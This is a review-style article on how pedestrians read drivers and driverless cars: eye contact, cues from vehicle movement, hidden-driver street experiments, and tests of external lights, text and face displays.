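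The task was easier than real life in other ways. Participants knew which car to look at and had nothing else to attend to, while a pedestrian may be checking the other lane or talking to a friend. The researchers excluded only three people for answering implausibly fast, so some careless answers probably remain, and someone in a hurry could easily choose "can't see."

These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, especially at close range. They are unlikely to overturn the finding for 25 or 30 metres, where about nine in ten answers to whether a driver was there at all were "can't see".

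#### Why people believe they do it

After looking at the photographs, participants answered the question again, and the share who thought pedestrians can make eye contact through a windscreen fell from 79% to 53%. So a few minutes of trying changed many people's minds, although some may have been judging the photographs and not their own experience of crossing roads.

AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that pedestrians explain their decisions to themselves afterwards. A pedestrian looks at the windscreen, the car slows, and she concludes that the driver saw her look. Usually he did see her, so her conclusion does no harm and she has no reason to question it. The commuter who takes a taxi passenger's nod for permission to cross makes the same kind of mistake. Both could have relied on the car's braking alone, but they attribute their decision to the person they saw inside.

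This also limits what the questionnaires can show. In Leeds, Athens and Munich, 27% of the pedestrians reported that a driver had made eye contact with them, but some may have inferred it from the way the car behaved.

### Looking in order to influence the driver

A pedestrian can affect a driver by looking at him even if she can't see him. She stands in the open, and he sits in a darker car behind glass that reflects the sky, so he can usually see her face better than she can see his.

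Field experiments suggest that drivers do respond to eye contact. Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015) found that significantly more drivers stopped at a pedestrian crossing when a pedestrian looked them in the eye than when the pedestrian looked above their heads. AlAdawy and colleagues cite this result, although it seems at first to count against their argument. The pedestrian faced the car in both cases, so drivers weren't just responding to someone who had turned towards the road. But a pedestrian told to stare at drivers knows she is doing it, and may also stand or lean a little differently.

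*From sight to insight* (Onkhar, 2025), a doctoral thesis on eye contact between drivers and pedestrians, lists other experiments with similar results. In three experiments from the 1970s, drivers slowed down or stopped more often for pedestrians or hitchhikers who looked at the approaching vehicle. In a 2016 study, drivers braked earlier and approached more slowly when a pedestrian working with the researchers made eye contact. These experiments measured what drivers did, which makes them more reliable on this point than asking people what works.

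This is consistent with the photographs. A pedestrian who stares at a windscreen and sees only reflections may still make the driver more likely to stop. If he stops, she believes they made eye contact, although only he could see her clearly.

Pedestrians look at drivers both to read their gaze and to influence what they do. A driverless car has no driver's gaze to read, but this matters little if pedestrians could seldom read it anyway. Whether a pedestrian's own look affects the car depends on whether its software uses the direction she is facing to predict what she will do.

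Drivers also use their eyes to influence each other, sometimes by looking away. Onkhar worked on an online survey of 3,857 drivers, whose reasons for making or avoiding eye contact fell into 15 categories. Some said they deliberately avoided other drivers' eyes, or pretended not to have seen them, to get the right of way. The designer Donald Norman described the same trick in the traffic circles of Mexico City. If a driver there let others see that he had noticed them, they sped ahead and left him to give way. The trick works only if people believe that a driver's eyes show what he knows. A driverless car has no eyes to watch, so drivers can't use the trick on it with their usual confidence or suspect it of using the trick on them.

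### What people say they would do

*Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2022) reports three French online surveys of 462 pedestrians, 279 cyclists and 202 kick-scooter riders. Respondents imagined wanting to cross at a crosswalk without traffic lights while a car approached. They rated how often they would seek eye contact to show the driver that they wanted to cross, on a six-point scale from "never" to "always". They separately rated how often they would make sure the driver had made eye contact before deciding to go.

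The role of the person in the driver's seat varied across four versions. In one, he drove an ordinary car, and in another he drove a car that could also drive itself. In the other two, the car drove itself while he either watched the road or did not.

Pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders all said they would seek eye contact less often with someone who was neither driving nor watching the road. Pedestrians' ratings were already lower when the person was watching the road but leaving the driving to the car. Leaving other influences aside, the person's state accounted for 22% of the variation in how often pedestrians said they would try to show that they wanted to cross, 25% for cyclists and 42% for scooter riders.

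People sensibly look for eye contact less when the person in the car has less control over it, so they don't seek it purely out of habit, at least when they think about it in advance. Pedestrians also said they would check for the driver's gaze slightly more often before deciding to cross if he was himself driving a car that could drive itself than if he was driving an ordinary one. Perhaps they wanted to be sure that he was in charge.

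The surveys are weaker evidence of what people do on the street. A written description told respondents who was driving and whether he was watching the road, which a real pedestrian would have to work out through the windscreen. The photograph test also gives reason to doubt what people report about their own eye contact. Answers about reading a driver and about influencing him followed much the same pattern, so the surveys don't show whether people distinguish between the two.

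### Fast approaches and slow encounters

Most findings that eye contact matters come from situations where the vehicle is slow or close. Onkhar studied one such situation in an online experiment with 1,835 participants from 64 countries. They watched animated videos from the viewpoint of a pedestrian at the kerb as a small car approached at 13 km/h, and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. In most of the videos, the car braked gently, stood still for about five seconds and drove off again. Depending on the video, the driver turned his head towards the pedestrian at different moments or not at all.

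The timing of the driver's look made a clear difference while the car was slowing down. When the car stopped, 31% of participants were pressing the key if the driver had not yet looked at the pedestrian, compared with 50% if he had turned towards her as the car began to brake. Eye contact that began with the braking also worked better than eye contact from the start of the video. Participants felt less safe if the driver looked away as the car came to a halt than if he had never looked at all.

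The car's movement still mattered more than the driver's look, which had little effect if the car didn't slow down. When the car pulled away after stopping, participants began releasing the key within about a third of a second, whether or not the driver was looking at them. A look at the wrong moment could also mislead participants. When the driver turned towards the pedestrian only as the car set off, participants rated his behaviour as counterintuitive, and their judgments of when it was safe to cross were the worst in the experiment.

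Participants began to respond to the driver's look only when the car was within about 20 to 25 metres. That is further than one would expect from the photographs, probably because the animation had a clear windscreen, a zoomed-in view and a visible turn of the head. A car covers that distance in five to seven seconds at 13 km/h, but in less than two at 50 km/h. So on a 50 km/h street, a pedestrian would usually have to decide whether to cross before the driver's head turn could help her, even if she could see it just as well.

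The experiment's limits probably exaggerate the effect of eye contact. Its title was "Eye contact in traffic", the instructions mentioned that some drivers would make eye contact, and after every video participants had to say whether the driver had done so, which would have made the driver hard to ignore. They also ran no risk of being hit, and about 8% kept holding the key when the car drove off. More than half of the participants lived in Venezuela, but the ratings and results were very similar in the other countries with many participants.

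Eye-tracking studies on real roads are rarer. Nathanael and colleagues (2019), whose work Onkhar describes, had drivers on urban roads wear glasses that recorded where they looked. Pedestrians looked towards the vehicle in 65% of interactions. In 11%, the driver also looked at the pedestrian's face, and in almost all of these the two settled who would go first without any other signal. This is the strongest evidence from real traffic that eye contact can resolve an encounter. However, only the drivers wore eye trackers, so the researchers could tell that pedestrians looked towards the vehicle but not whether they looked at the driver's eyes.

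Onkhar tried to close this gap by fitting both the driver and the pedestrian with eye trackers. Thirty participants played a pedestrian in front of a stationary car, indoors, and the system recorded eye contact when each person's gaze was within four degrees of the other's eyes. Four degrees is about 70 centimetres at 10 metres, so a look at the driver's chest or the steering wheel could still count as eye contact. The method also can't show whether the pedestrian actually saw the driver's eyes or only looked towards them. In another study, pedestrians wearing eye trackers walked through a car park, where cars move slowly and pass close by. When they looked towards an approaching vehicle, they looked at its driver in a quarter of cases.

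In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Yee Mun Lee, who led the study of 701 interactions, and Josh Domeyer conclude from recent work that road users rely on movement early in an encounter and use explicit signals more often as they get closer. In one study of drivers and pedestrians in the United States, both sides exchanged cues through movement, gaze or waving in 60% of encounters. The share was lowest at zebra crossings and stop signs, probably because the rules there leave less to negotiate.

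Distance and speed explain most of the conflict in the evidence. On a street where cars travel at 50 km/h, a pedestrian usually decides whether to cross based on the car's distance and speed, before she could see the driver's eyes. In a car park, in a narrow street or in front of a car that has stopped for no obvious reason, she has time to look, and the driver's gaze can sway her decision when the car's movement leaves her unsure. This fits Dey and Terken's suggestion, reported by AlAdawy and colleagues, that pedestrians look for eye contact mainly when a car behaves unexpectedly.

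It is unclear how often those slow encounters depend on gaze. Lee and colleagues say that their results may not hold on slower roads, or when two road users are stuck and one of them must give way. The 11% from the eye-tracking study is the best available figure for urban roads, but it comes from a single study. If it is roughly right, a driverless car removes a cue that settles perhaps one encounter in ten, probably the awkward ones. Experiments with hidden drivers address the separate question of how people react when they notice that the driver's seat is empty.

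### What drivers show by moving

If pedestrians mostly decide by how vehicles move, it helps to know which aspects of movement they read. Barry Brown, who leads a research project on driverless cars in traffic at Stockholm University, and his colleagues studied video of traffic in five countries and identified five elements: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping.

**Gaps** are the spaces that road users leave between each other. When a motorway driver drops back from the car in front, a driver in the next lane can take the space as an invitation to move in. Lee and Domeyer's editorial describes a German study in which drivers gave spoken accounts of lane changes. About 45% of the cues they mentioned concerned context, such as the spacing of vehicles, and 42% concerned movement.

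A driver's speed shows whether he intends to go first. A waiting cyclist can tell that a driver who slows well before a junction will probably give way and that one who speeds up won't. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes showing intentions by driving slowly or quickly as a fundamental skill and says computers struggle with this kind of social interaction. Slowing early is therefore useful for a driverless car even when it could safely brake later, because people can see sooner what it will do.

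**Position** means where a vehicle is on the road and which way it is drifting. In a British experiment that put a driver and a pedestrian in linked simulators, drivers moved towards the pedestrian when they were going to yield and away from her when they were not. The extra space meant that the driver was making room to pass, though a pedestrian might mistake it for courtesy.

**Indicating** is the only one of the five that normally involves an explicit signal, but other drivers read it together with movement. A driver may drift towards the line before he indicates a lane change, so the driver behind can already tell what he plans to do. In the German study, explicit cues such as indicators made up only 13% of what drivers mentioned.

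Stopping is the clearest way to give way, but drivers often don't stop. At the Munich zebra crossing, where pedestrians had priority, Lee and colleagues found that 73% of vehicles slowed and 55% stopped. The shares were much lower at the sites where drivers had priority. Lee and colleagues suggest that an automated vehicle could also give way by slowing without stopping, which would keep traffic moving. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, pedestrians often started crossing before the vehicle had stopped, while in others they mostly waited until it had.

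## Street experiments with a hidden driver

Every car in the traffic studies had a driver, so those studies can't show what pedestrians do when they see an empty driver's seat. In 2015, researchers at Stanford University tested this by disguising a driver as a car seat and filming the people he encountered as he drove around campus.

### How to hide a driver

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) describe hiding a driver in a car-seat costume. They shaped wire mesh into a seat, stiffened it with papier-mâché and pulled an ordinary seat cover over it. Around the driver's head they used only thin black fabric, which he could see through. He wore black clothes and gloves and steered with the bottom of the wheel to hide his hands from people outside. The car was an electric Volkswagen Golf with fake lidar, radar and cameras, and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car".

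The driver first learned the route without the costume, then practised driving in it when no pedestrians were around. During the experiment, a colleague told him by radio which way pedestrians were walking and how fast, so that he could reach the crossing just as they did. Afterwards, interviewers approached people, told them about the study and asked about the car, starting with a general question about what had happened.

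Hiding the driver is a version of the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a concealed person does the work of a machine. The researchers had little choice but to hide the operator, because California then required one in the driver's seat of every self-driving car on public roads, and pedestrians who saw him would have taken him for the driver. The researchers couldn't announce the test either. A Cornell Tech team that used the method in other countries found that people who knew about a test expected to see something special, according to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*.

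Ford and Virginia Tech's transportation institute also used the disguise, sending a van with a driver in a "seat suit" along public roads in northern Virginia. Business Insider quotes a Ford researcher as saying the company wanted to test a way of communicating with pedestrians and cyclists. The institute tested the van for several months, first in controlled areas, then on quiet roads and finally in a city, according to eWeek's *Virginia Tech Testing Public's Reaction to 'Driverless' Vehicles*.

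Researchers can now study real driverless cars. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, worked with 33 participants in an area where commercial driverless taxis operate, and Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed Americans who encounter such cars on public roads. But a driverless taxi differs from an ordinary car in two ways: its driver's seat is empty and software is driving it. When a hidden driver makes the seat look empty, a person is still driving, so researchers can study the effect of the empty seat alone. They can also have the driver misbehave on purpose, or fit the car with a display that no company has put into service.

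### What people did at Stanford

Rothenbücher and colleagues filmed 67 people, 49 of them at a car park exit that crosses a pavement, where pedestrians have right of way. They filmed the other 18 at a traffic circle, where they were mainly interested in cyclists, who rode too fast to stop and interview safely.

On the first day, the hidden driver drove conservatively. On the second, he approached faster and stopped later. He also moved forward briefly after a full stop, just as the pedestrian was about to cross, to imitate a car with unreliable pedestrian detection.

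Of the 30 people interviewed, 24 (80%) had noticed that there was no driver and 26 (87%) thought the car was driving itself. These figures may be a little high, because the interviewers ended up asking whether people "could tell that there was no driver", which partly gives away the answer. But the video shows people photographing the car and talking about it with friends.

Almost everyone still crossed in front of the car. Only two people clearly walked around it, both on the day it restarted after stopping. Leaving out cyclists, that is two of about 49 people, or 4%. When a UC San Diego Design Lab team drove a "self-driving" golf cart along a public pier, most people also walked in front of it as if nothing were unusual.

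Rothenbücher and colleagues judged from people's paths that they crossed normally, but they didn't film an ordinary car at the same spot for comparison. Some people would walk around a car that lurched forward as they stepped out, whoever was driving, so the fact that two people avoided this car is weak evidence that the empty seat deterred them.

### Breaking a rule to see what people do

The researchers called their study a breaching experiment, a method they took from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. The experimenter breaks a rule that everyone takes for granted, for example by facing the back wall of a lift, and watches how others react. People typically look to one another to confirm that something is odd, or become embarrassed or angry. They may also try to repair the situation, perhaps with a joke.

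The rule here was that a moving car has a driver. Rothenbücher and colleagues wrote out how they expected a pedestrian to interact with an ordinary car. Both approach, the pedestrian makes eye contact, the driver returns it and shows whether he will give way, and then one of them goes. They expected this sequence to fail at the eye contact when the driver's seat looked empty, and people to try to repair it by searching for a driver, staring at the seat, trying to talk to the driver or asking others about him.

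Many people looked for a driver and saw none. Most then simply crossed. The clearest repairs came when the car restarted after a full stop. People slowed down or stopped, looked again for a driver, and watched the car's movement to work out what it would do. One described waiting, starting to cross and then stopping again because the car "intended to start". The two who walked around the car had also looked for a driver to clear up the confusion.

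The researchers hid the driver to break the usual pattern, but the false start disturbed people far more. We would expect this from Dennett's account, because a false start hides the car's goal. Rothenbücher and colleagues add that pedestrians are used to crossing without seeing the driver, for instance at night. This agrees with the photograph test, in which people could see little through the windscreen. Pedestrians may still look to the driver when the car's movement makes no sense, but two people are too few to show how much this matters.

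People were also forgiving. Only one person seemed upset when the car crept forward, and that person said they would have reacted much worse to a human driver. Of the 22 people who answered, 19 said the car did what they expected. Some trusted the car because it was a machine, reasoning that "there are no human errors, there are just car sensors", while others trusted it less because it was a machine.

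Rothenbücher and colleagues conclude that designers may not need to replace the driver's gaze with special lights or a robotic face, although the car might warn people who come too close. Their evidence supports this conclusion for a car that stops clearly at a crossing where it has to stop, but we can infer little from it about streets where pedestrians must negotiate for a gap in traffic.

### The Netherlands and Mexico

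Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, repeated the experiment with 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands and concluded that people there do change their behaviour when they meet a car with a hidden driver. For example, people in groups looked at the seemingly driverless car for longer than people on their own did, but looked at an ordinary car for less time. Perhaps people in a group normally rely on one another to watch the traffic, but point out a car with no driver. A long look may therefore show curiosity rather than worry about safety.

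The researchers also showed videos of hidden-driver cars to 101 people online. These viewers were less likely to believe the car was driving itself than people who had encountered one on the street. Noticing that no driver was visible was the only significant predictor of this belief, so the seat costume probably does more to create the illusion than any other feature of the car.

*¡Vamos!* (2018) compares the reactions of 113 pedestrians in Mexico City with those of 81 in Colima, a smaller Mexican city near the coast. Those in Mexico City kept their pace and more often crossed in front of the car, while those in Colima more often stopped. According to The Drive, some people in Mexico City nudged their friends towards the car for fun, and people in Colima tended to let it go first. The difference may come from how people usually cross in each city. Pedestrians used to dense traffic that rarely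 stops for them might walk in front of any slow car, whether or not they can see a driver.

The Drive also quotes a Dutch pedestrian who found the car "creepy" and tried to get away from it. Few people seem to have reacted that strongly, but the remark shows that someone can dislike a driverless car even when most people nearby walk past it.

### Why Swedish pedestrians hesitated

A Swedish experiment seems to contradict the Stanford result. *Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles* (Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes how Victor Malmsten Lundgren and others tested 13 pedestrians on a dead-end street in Gothenburg. They hid the steering wheel of a right-hand-drive Volvo and fitted a dummy wheel on the left, so that the person in the left seat appeared to be driving and the real driver looked like a passenger.

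The person at the dummy wheel sought eye contact with the pedestrian, talked on the phone or read a newspaper. In the last encounters, the left seat was empty. Pedestrians were less willing to cross when the supposed driver was inattentive, and a great majority felt unsafe. Eye contact made the encounters calm. The participants said they would look for confirmation from the driver, and that future automated vehicles should show pedestrians what the vehicles are about to do.

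Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018) call the Stanford and Gothenburg findings "somewhat contradictory" in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*. Most of the contradiction arises because the two experiments measured different things.

In Gothenburg, the pedestrians could not judge the car by its braking. In some encounters, it approached at 7 km/h without slowing down, and they had to turn away when they would no longer feel comfortable crossing. In others, they stood with their backs to the road until the car had stopped, then turned round and said whether they would cross. A pedestrian who turns round and sees a car standing two metres from the crossing doesn't know if it has stopped for her or is about to drive off, so the person at the wheel is the best evidence she has. At Stanford, by contrast, people could watch the car slow down and stop.

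The Gothenburg participants also thought that someone reading at the wheel was a distracted human driver and didn't suspect automation, so it was sensible for them to hesitate. The encounters with an empty left seat should be a better comparison with Stanford, but they always came last, and the real driver was still visible on the other side. Some participants couldn't understand that the car was supposed to be driving itself.

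Finally, the participants in Gothenburg did not have to cross. They stood still, answered questions and rated their feelings after each encounter, while the people at Stanford were on their way somewhere. Some people at Stanford also reported unease but crossed anyway, saying that they "didn't feel very comfortable" or "kept an eye out while crossing".

The 2018 experiments support this reading. In one, 24 pedestrians in a car park met an ordinary car, a seemingly automated car, and the same automated car with a light display that showed its mode and intentions. They said they felt significantly less safe with the automated car without the display than with the ordinary car or the automated car with the display. This is good evidence that a missing driver can make people feel less safe, but it doesn't show how many would refuse to cross.

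### A face on the bonnet in Nottingham

In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) used a hidden driver to test whether external displays could take the driver's place. They drove a Nissan Leaf around the University of Nottingham campus past three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point. The driver gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. A second researcher sat in the back, in full view like a taxi passenger, and changed the displays with push buttons.

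The team tested three designs in blue-green lights and also drove the car without a display:

- **The face** appeared on a panel on the bonnet. Its eyes moved from side to side until someone was waiting. Then they turned towards the pedestrian, the face smiled and a speech bubble read "I'm giving way".
- **The abstract eye** was a light on a strip above the windscreen. It moved from side to side, then narrowed and blinked on the side where someone was waiting.
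- **The car symbol** appeared on the bonnet panel with the words "giving way", while the light strip showed on which side the car had noticed someone.

The researchers filmed 520 pedestrians and received 64 answers to an online survey, for which each person chose the display they had seen.

| Display | People filmed | Made a gesture | Average look | Sure of the message | Trusted the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
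| Face | 276 | 25 | 2.9 s | 15 of 23 | 12 of 23 |
| Abstract eye | 74 | 16 | 1.9 s | 4 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Car symbol | 71 | 13 | 2.3 s | 16 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| None | 99 | 9 | 1.9 s | not asked | not asked |

People looked longest at the face and liked it slightly more than the others, though the difference in liking was not statistically significant. Large and colleagues write that the face also earned the highest ratings for clarity, confidence and trust, but their counts support this only for clarity, where it led by one person. More people trusted the plain car symbol, although a gap of four people in groups of 23 could easily be chance. The clearest result is that the abstract eye confused people. It was the only design that didn't use the panel on the bonnet, so its position may have been as much of a problem as its appearance.

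Pedestrians took an average of 8.5 seconds to cross in front of the face and 7.6 seconds when there was no display. Large and colleagues put this down to curiosity, since people said they understood the message. Crowding may also have contributed. The team filmed each design for about the same time, but roughly three to four times as many people crossed in front of the face, so the crossings must have been busier. People walk more slowly in a crowd, and the Dutch study found that groups look longer at a car without a driver.

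The displays had little effect on whether people crossed. Only four of the 520 people went behind the car, three when it showed the face and one when it had no display. Of the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 25 hadn't noticed a display before they decided, and only 10 said a display had influenced them. About 80% of respondents named the car's speed, distance or position as the most important information. But when respondents were asked what they would expect a future automated vehicle to communicate, most answers were about explicit signals such as gestures, lights and sounds.

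#### Waving at an empty seat

In Nottingham, 63 pedestrians (12%) gestured at the car, and 47 of these seemed to be thanking it. The rate is higher than the 5% that Lee and colleagues recorded across their six sites, but close to the 11% (8 of 71) they saw at the zebra crossing in Munich. People may wave more at crossings where cars give way.

Many people probably thought the car had a driver, so they may not have been treating the car itself as a person. *Ghost Busting*, an early summary of the study by Large, Hallewell and colleagues, states that over 80% of survey respondents believed the car was driving on its own. The full results show that only 33 of the 64 said yes, while another 20 weren't sure. The car had no fake sensors or stickers announcing that it was autonomous, and a group of students spotted the driver's arms on the first day.

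Even those who knew the seat was empty may have waved out of habit, or to the passenger. A wave of thanks does no harm, because the pedestrian doesn't need the car to understand it. The nine people who gestured that they wanted to cross are more of a concern, because a real driverless car might not understand the gesture.

### Novelty, campuses and human driving

The hidden driver is also the method's main weakness, because he drives like a human. Rothenbücher and colleagues had only anecdotes about how autonomous cars drove, and they trained their driver to accelerate in a way that would attract attention. He heard by radio that a pedestrian was coming, perhaps before a real car's software would have detected one. In Nottingham, the driver braked gently and had someone in the back helping him watch the road. The researchers didn't record the car's speed or braking, so they can't rule out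 that he drove slightly differently with different displays.

Habibovic and colleagues raised a related problem in 2016. A human driver's performance varies, and the driver and pedestrian probably adapt to each other. For example, the driver might brake a little earlier because the pedestrian looks nervous. Hidden-driver studies therefore show that people accept an empty seat in a car that drives like a considerate person. Studies of driverless taxis in service need to examine how people respond when software brakes late or waits too long.

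The sites also made crossing easy. Pedestrians had priority at the Stanford car park and at three of the four crossing points in Nottingham, where the speed limit was 20 mph. Most of the people studied were connected with a university. The Gothenburg team recruited its participants at a technical university, and 42 of the 64 survey respondents in Nottingham were under 25. Stanford is in Silicon Valley, where people may know more about automation than elsewhere. The Nottingham team also approached people who had reacted noticeably to the car, so the survey probably overstates how much the car affected pedestrians.

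Novelty could bias the results in either direction. Some pedestrians stopped halfway across to take a photograph, which made their crossing look more hesitant than it was. Others may have crossed out of curiosity, like the Nottingham respondent who wanted to see whether the car would stop. First encounters also don't show what people learn from later ones. According to The Drive, the Cornell team moved its experiments abroad partly because people in the San Francisco Bay Area were already used to seeing autonomous vehicles.

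### A person in the seat who isn't driving

A pedestrian can see from an empty driver's seat that there is no driver to look at. But in some automated vehicles, a person sits behind the wheel without driving, and the pedestrian may mistake that person for the driver. Rothenbücher and colleagues suggested a test in which the hidden driver would sit on the right of a right-hand-drive car while someone on the left ate, read or put on makeup. The Gothenburg experiment had already used much the same arrangement.

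SWOV's *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* describes a Dutch experiment on a closed road with 24 participants. A passenger steered with a joystick while a pretend driver sat in the driver's seat, sometimes reading a newspaper. In some versions, signs on the car read "self-driving". The researchers measured the smallest gap in which participants would start to cross and asked how stressed they felt. Neither differed significantly between the ordinary car and the seemingly automated ones, but most participants said that the car's appearance had influenced them.

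With 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, what participants said about the car differed from what they did, as at Stanford. The Gothenburg pedestrians, who couldn't use the car's braking as a cue, reacted much more strongly to the person with the newspaper.

If this person is reading, a pedestrian may conclude that nobody has noticed her and wait at the kerb, even though the software has detected her and the car is about to stop. If he looks up and smiles, she may make the opposite mistake and take the smile as permission to cross, which is what worries Schieben and colleagues. Pedestrians in the French surveys said they would seek eye contact less with someone who wasn't driving, but they had been told that he wasn't. The Gothenburg participants had to judge for themselves, and they took him for a distracted driver.

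## Tests of lights, text and eyes on the outside of cars

In Nottingham, more than half of the survey respondents who had been waiting to cross decided whether to go before they noticed the car's display. People notice and respond to external displays much more readily in virtual reality, where researchers run many of their tests.

Tran and colleagues searched four databases and the references of earlier reviews, and collected 620 publications from 2014 to 2025 on displays on the outside of vehicles. Hardly any appeared before 2017. Of the 620, 424 involve pedestrians, 73 human drivers and 51 cyclists, and the vehicle is usually a passenger car. Lights are the most common design, with 163 publications, followed by screens (153), human-like features such as eyes (47), sounds (44) and projections on the road (37). Far fewer publications cover the conditions a display on sale would face. Ten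 concern vehicles in service or tests on real roads; 14 deal with malfunctions, misleading signals or excessive trust; and 11 focus on people with disabilities.

Fifty-five of the 620 are earlier reviews. They agree that pedestrians sometimes need more information than the car's movement gives them. They also agree that messages should be easy to understand, and should describe what the car is doing and leave the decision to the pedestrian. The reviews disagree about whether cars need displays and which kind works best. Some of the experiments they cover found that people prefer advice to information about the car, while others found no difference. Signals about what the car will do usually score better than signals about what it has detected.

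Tran and colleagues could not combine the results into one overall estimate because researchers often defined the same measure, such as trust, differently, and some did not report the size of the effects they found.

### Why virtual reality gives clearer answers

In a typical virtual reality test, a participant wears a headset and sees a street with a car approaching. She walks across when she thinks it is safe, and the software records when she sets off and where she looks. The researchers can show her the same car approaching with and without a display on its exterior, so any difference in her timing comes from the display or from chance.

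According to Tran and colleagues, laboratory tests of these displays tend to give clear, positive results, while physical prototypes and hidden-driver studies give mixed and sometimes inconclusive ones. This is partly because laboratory studies mostly record reaction times and errors, whereas studies in real traffic often rely on ratings. Real streets also add variation that can hide a small effect, such as sunlight washing out the lights or a bus going past.

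Virtual reality can also make displays seem more effective than they are. Participants can't get hurt and have nothing else to think about. They see nearly the same scene many times with only the display changing, so they can easily guess what the researchers want to know. In several recent experiments, the automated car also stopped every time, so participants could learn within a few trials that the light meant they could go.

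An inconclusive street test with 20 or 30 people doesn't show that a display is useless. But a display that works well in a virtual reality headset won't help people on a busy street if they don't notice it.

### Light bands

A light band is a strip of lights, usually across the front of the car, that changes when the car begins to give way. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, tested one in virtual reality with 40 people aged 21 to 30, most of them students. Each participant crossed a two-lane road on foot, drove a car using a steering wheel and pedals, and rode a stationary bicycle. A cyan band ran around all four sides of the automated car and pulsed slowly when the car was giving way. Nobody explained the light to the participants. Each went through 18 scenes, half with the band and half without. Some scenes included bystanders or crossing traffic.

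The band improved ratings among drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Average trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 on a five-point scale, and perceived safety rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3. With the band, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner and cyclists entered 1.4 seconds later, but there was no reliable difference for pedestrians.

The drivers were deadlocked because three cars had arrived at a junction without signs, and under German priority rules each had to wait for another. None of the cars was moving, so the participant had no motion cues, and the light gave her information she couldn't otherwise have had. The cyclists, by contrast, had right of way over a car turning across their path and could have ridden on. In most scenes they looked at the car more when it had the light band, so perhaps they slowed down to work out what the light meant.

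Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups. The ratings support this, but the cyclists' delay is a reason for caution, because a signal meant to reassure people with priority shouldn't slow them down.

### Light and braking on a real automated car

*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a car that really drove itself, at a crosswalk on a Spanish university campus. A backup driver sat at the wheel, but the 32 participants knew he would intervene only in an emergency. The car approached at 30 km/h and began braking either 40 or 20 metres from its stopping point. With constant braking, the gentler stop takes almost ten seconds and the harder one just under five.

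In half of these runs, a strip of lights on the front bumper shone red while the car was cruising and green once it started to brake. The pedestrian stood with her back to the road, turned round when a researcher asked her to, and walked towards the crosswalk. Before these runs, the researchers always had the car drive through once without stopping, so that participants would not assume it would stop. The researchers mainly measured how far away the car was when the pedestrian stepped into its lane.

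People stepped out while the car was further away when it braked gently, with or without the light. With gentle braking, the light made them step out earlier still. With hard braking, it made them more confident that the car would give way, but they didn't step out any earlier. With the light, they were also more confident when the braking was gentle than when it was hard. Without the light, their stated confidence was about the same for both kinds of braking, so questionnaires alone would not have shown that braking affected when they crossed.

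Izquierdo and colleagues infer that the risk people see in the car's movement matters more than the display. A simpler possible explanation is that, when the car braked hard, the light turned green only 20 metres before the stopping point, which left little time for anyone to cross earlier. Crossing earlier is also not always better, since it is sensible to wait when a car brakes late.

The "hard" braking was also mild, at 1.7 metres per second squared, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a light on a car that is braking sharply. Unlike passers-by, participants had also learned beforehand what the colours meant.

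### Text, symbols and speech

In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) compared several displays in virtual reality with 32 people, 16 of them deaf or hard of hearing. Participants walked on a platform to cross a virtual two-lane road with nine ordinary cars and one automated car, which was the only one that stopped for them. The automated car had no active display, a pulsing cyan light, the light with the words "SLOWING" and then "STOPPED", or the light with a standing figure that changed to a walking one. In half the runs, the car also announced aloud that it was slowing down and that it had stopped.

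| Display | Average time before stepping into the road | Trust (1 to 5) | Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 s | 3.30 | 0.27 | 0 of 32 |
| Light | 6.4 s | 3.78 | 1.30 | 1 of 32 |
| Light and text | 6.0 s | 4.30 | 2.12 | 12 of 32 |
| Light and symbol | 6.1 s | 4.25 | 2.01 | 19 of 32 |

All three visual displays shortened people's response time, measured from when the car began to slow down, by up to about a second. They didn't reliably change how often people stepped out before the car had stopped completely. Speech raised trust and perceived safety but had no reliable effect on timing.

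Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the automated car for an average of five seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds for hearing participants. They may have looked longer because they rely more on sight, but they were also 20 years older on average, so age could explain some or all of the difference. Both groups rated visual displays as more necessary than spoken ones.

The symbol may have been popular partly because it was familiar. A standing figure that changes to a walking one looks like a pedestrian traffic light, which tells people when to walk. Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid giving instructions, but some participants could well have read the symbol as an instruction.

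#### Telling people beforehand what a message means

A message in plain words can still be unclear. Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, fitted a car with a hidden driver and a screen that read "UGOKIMASEN", Japanese for "not moving". They chose the phrase partly because it is vague and could make a pedestrian think the car had broken down and needed help. The message appeared after the car stopped, then blinked twice before the car drove off.

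The 32 participants, aged 23 to 68, crossed in front of the car 20 times in an underground car park in Japan. For the first five crossings, someone who seemed to be the driver waved them across. For the next five, the driver's seat was empty and there was no display. For another five, the display was on. Then the participants read an explanation of the display's message, watched a demonstration and crossed five more times.

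People were more uncertain around the driverless car without a display than around the car with a driver. After the explanation, they found the car's intentions easier to understand and its behaviour easier to predict, and they hesitated about as little as they had with a human driver. Their walking speeds also varied less from one crossing to the next.

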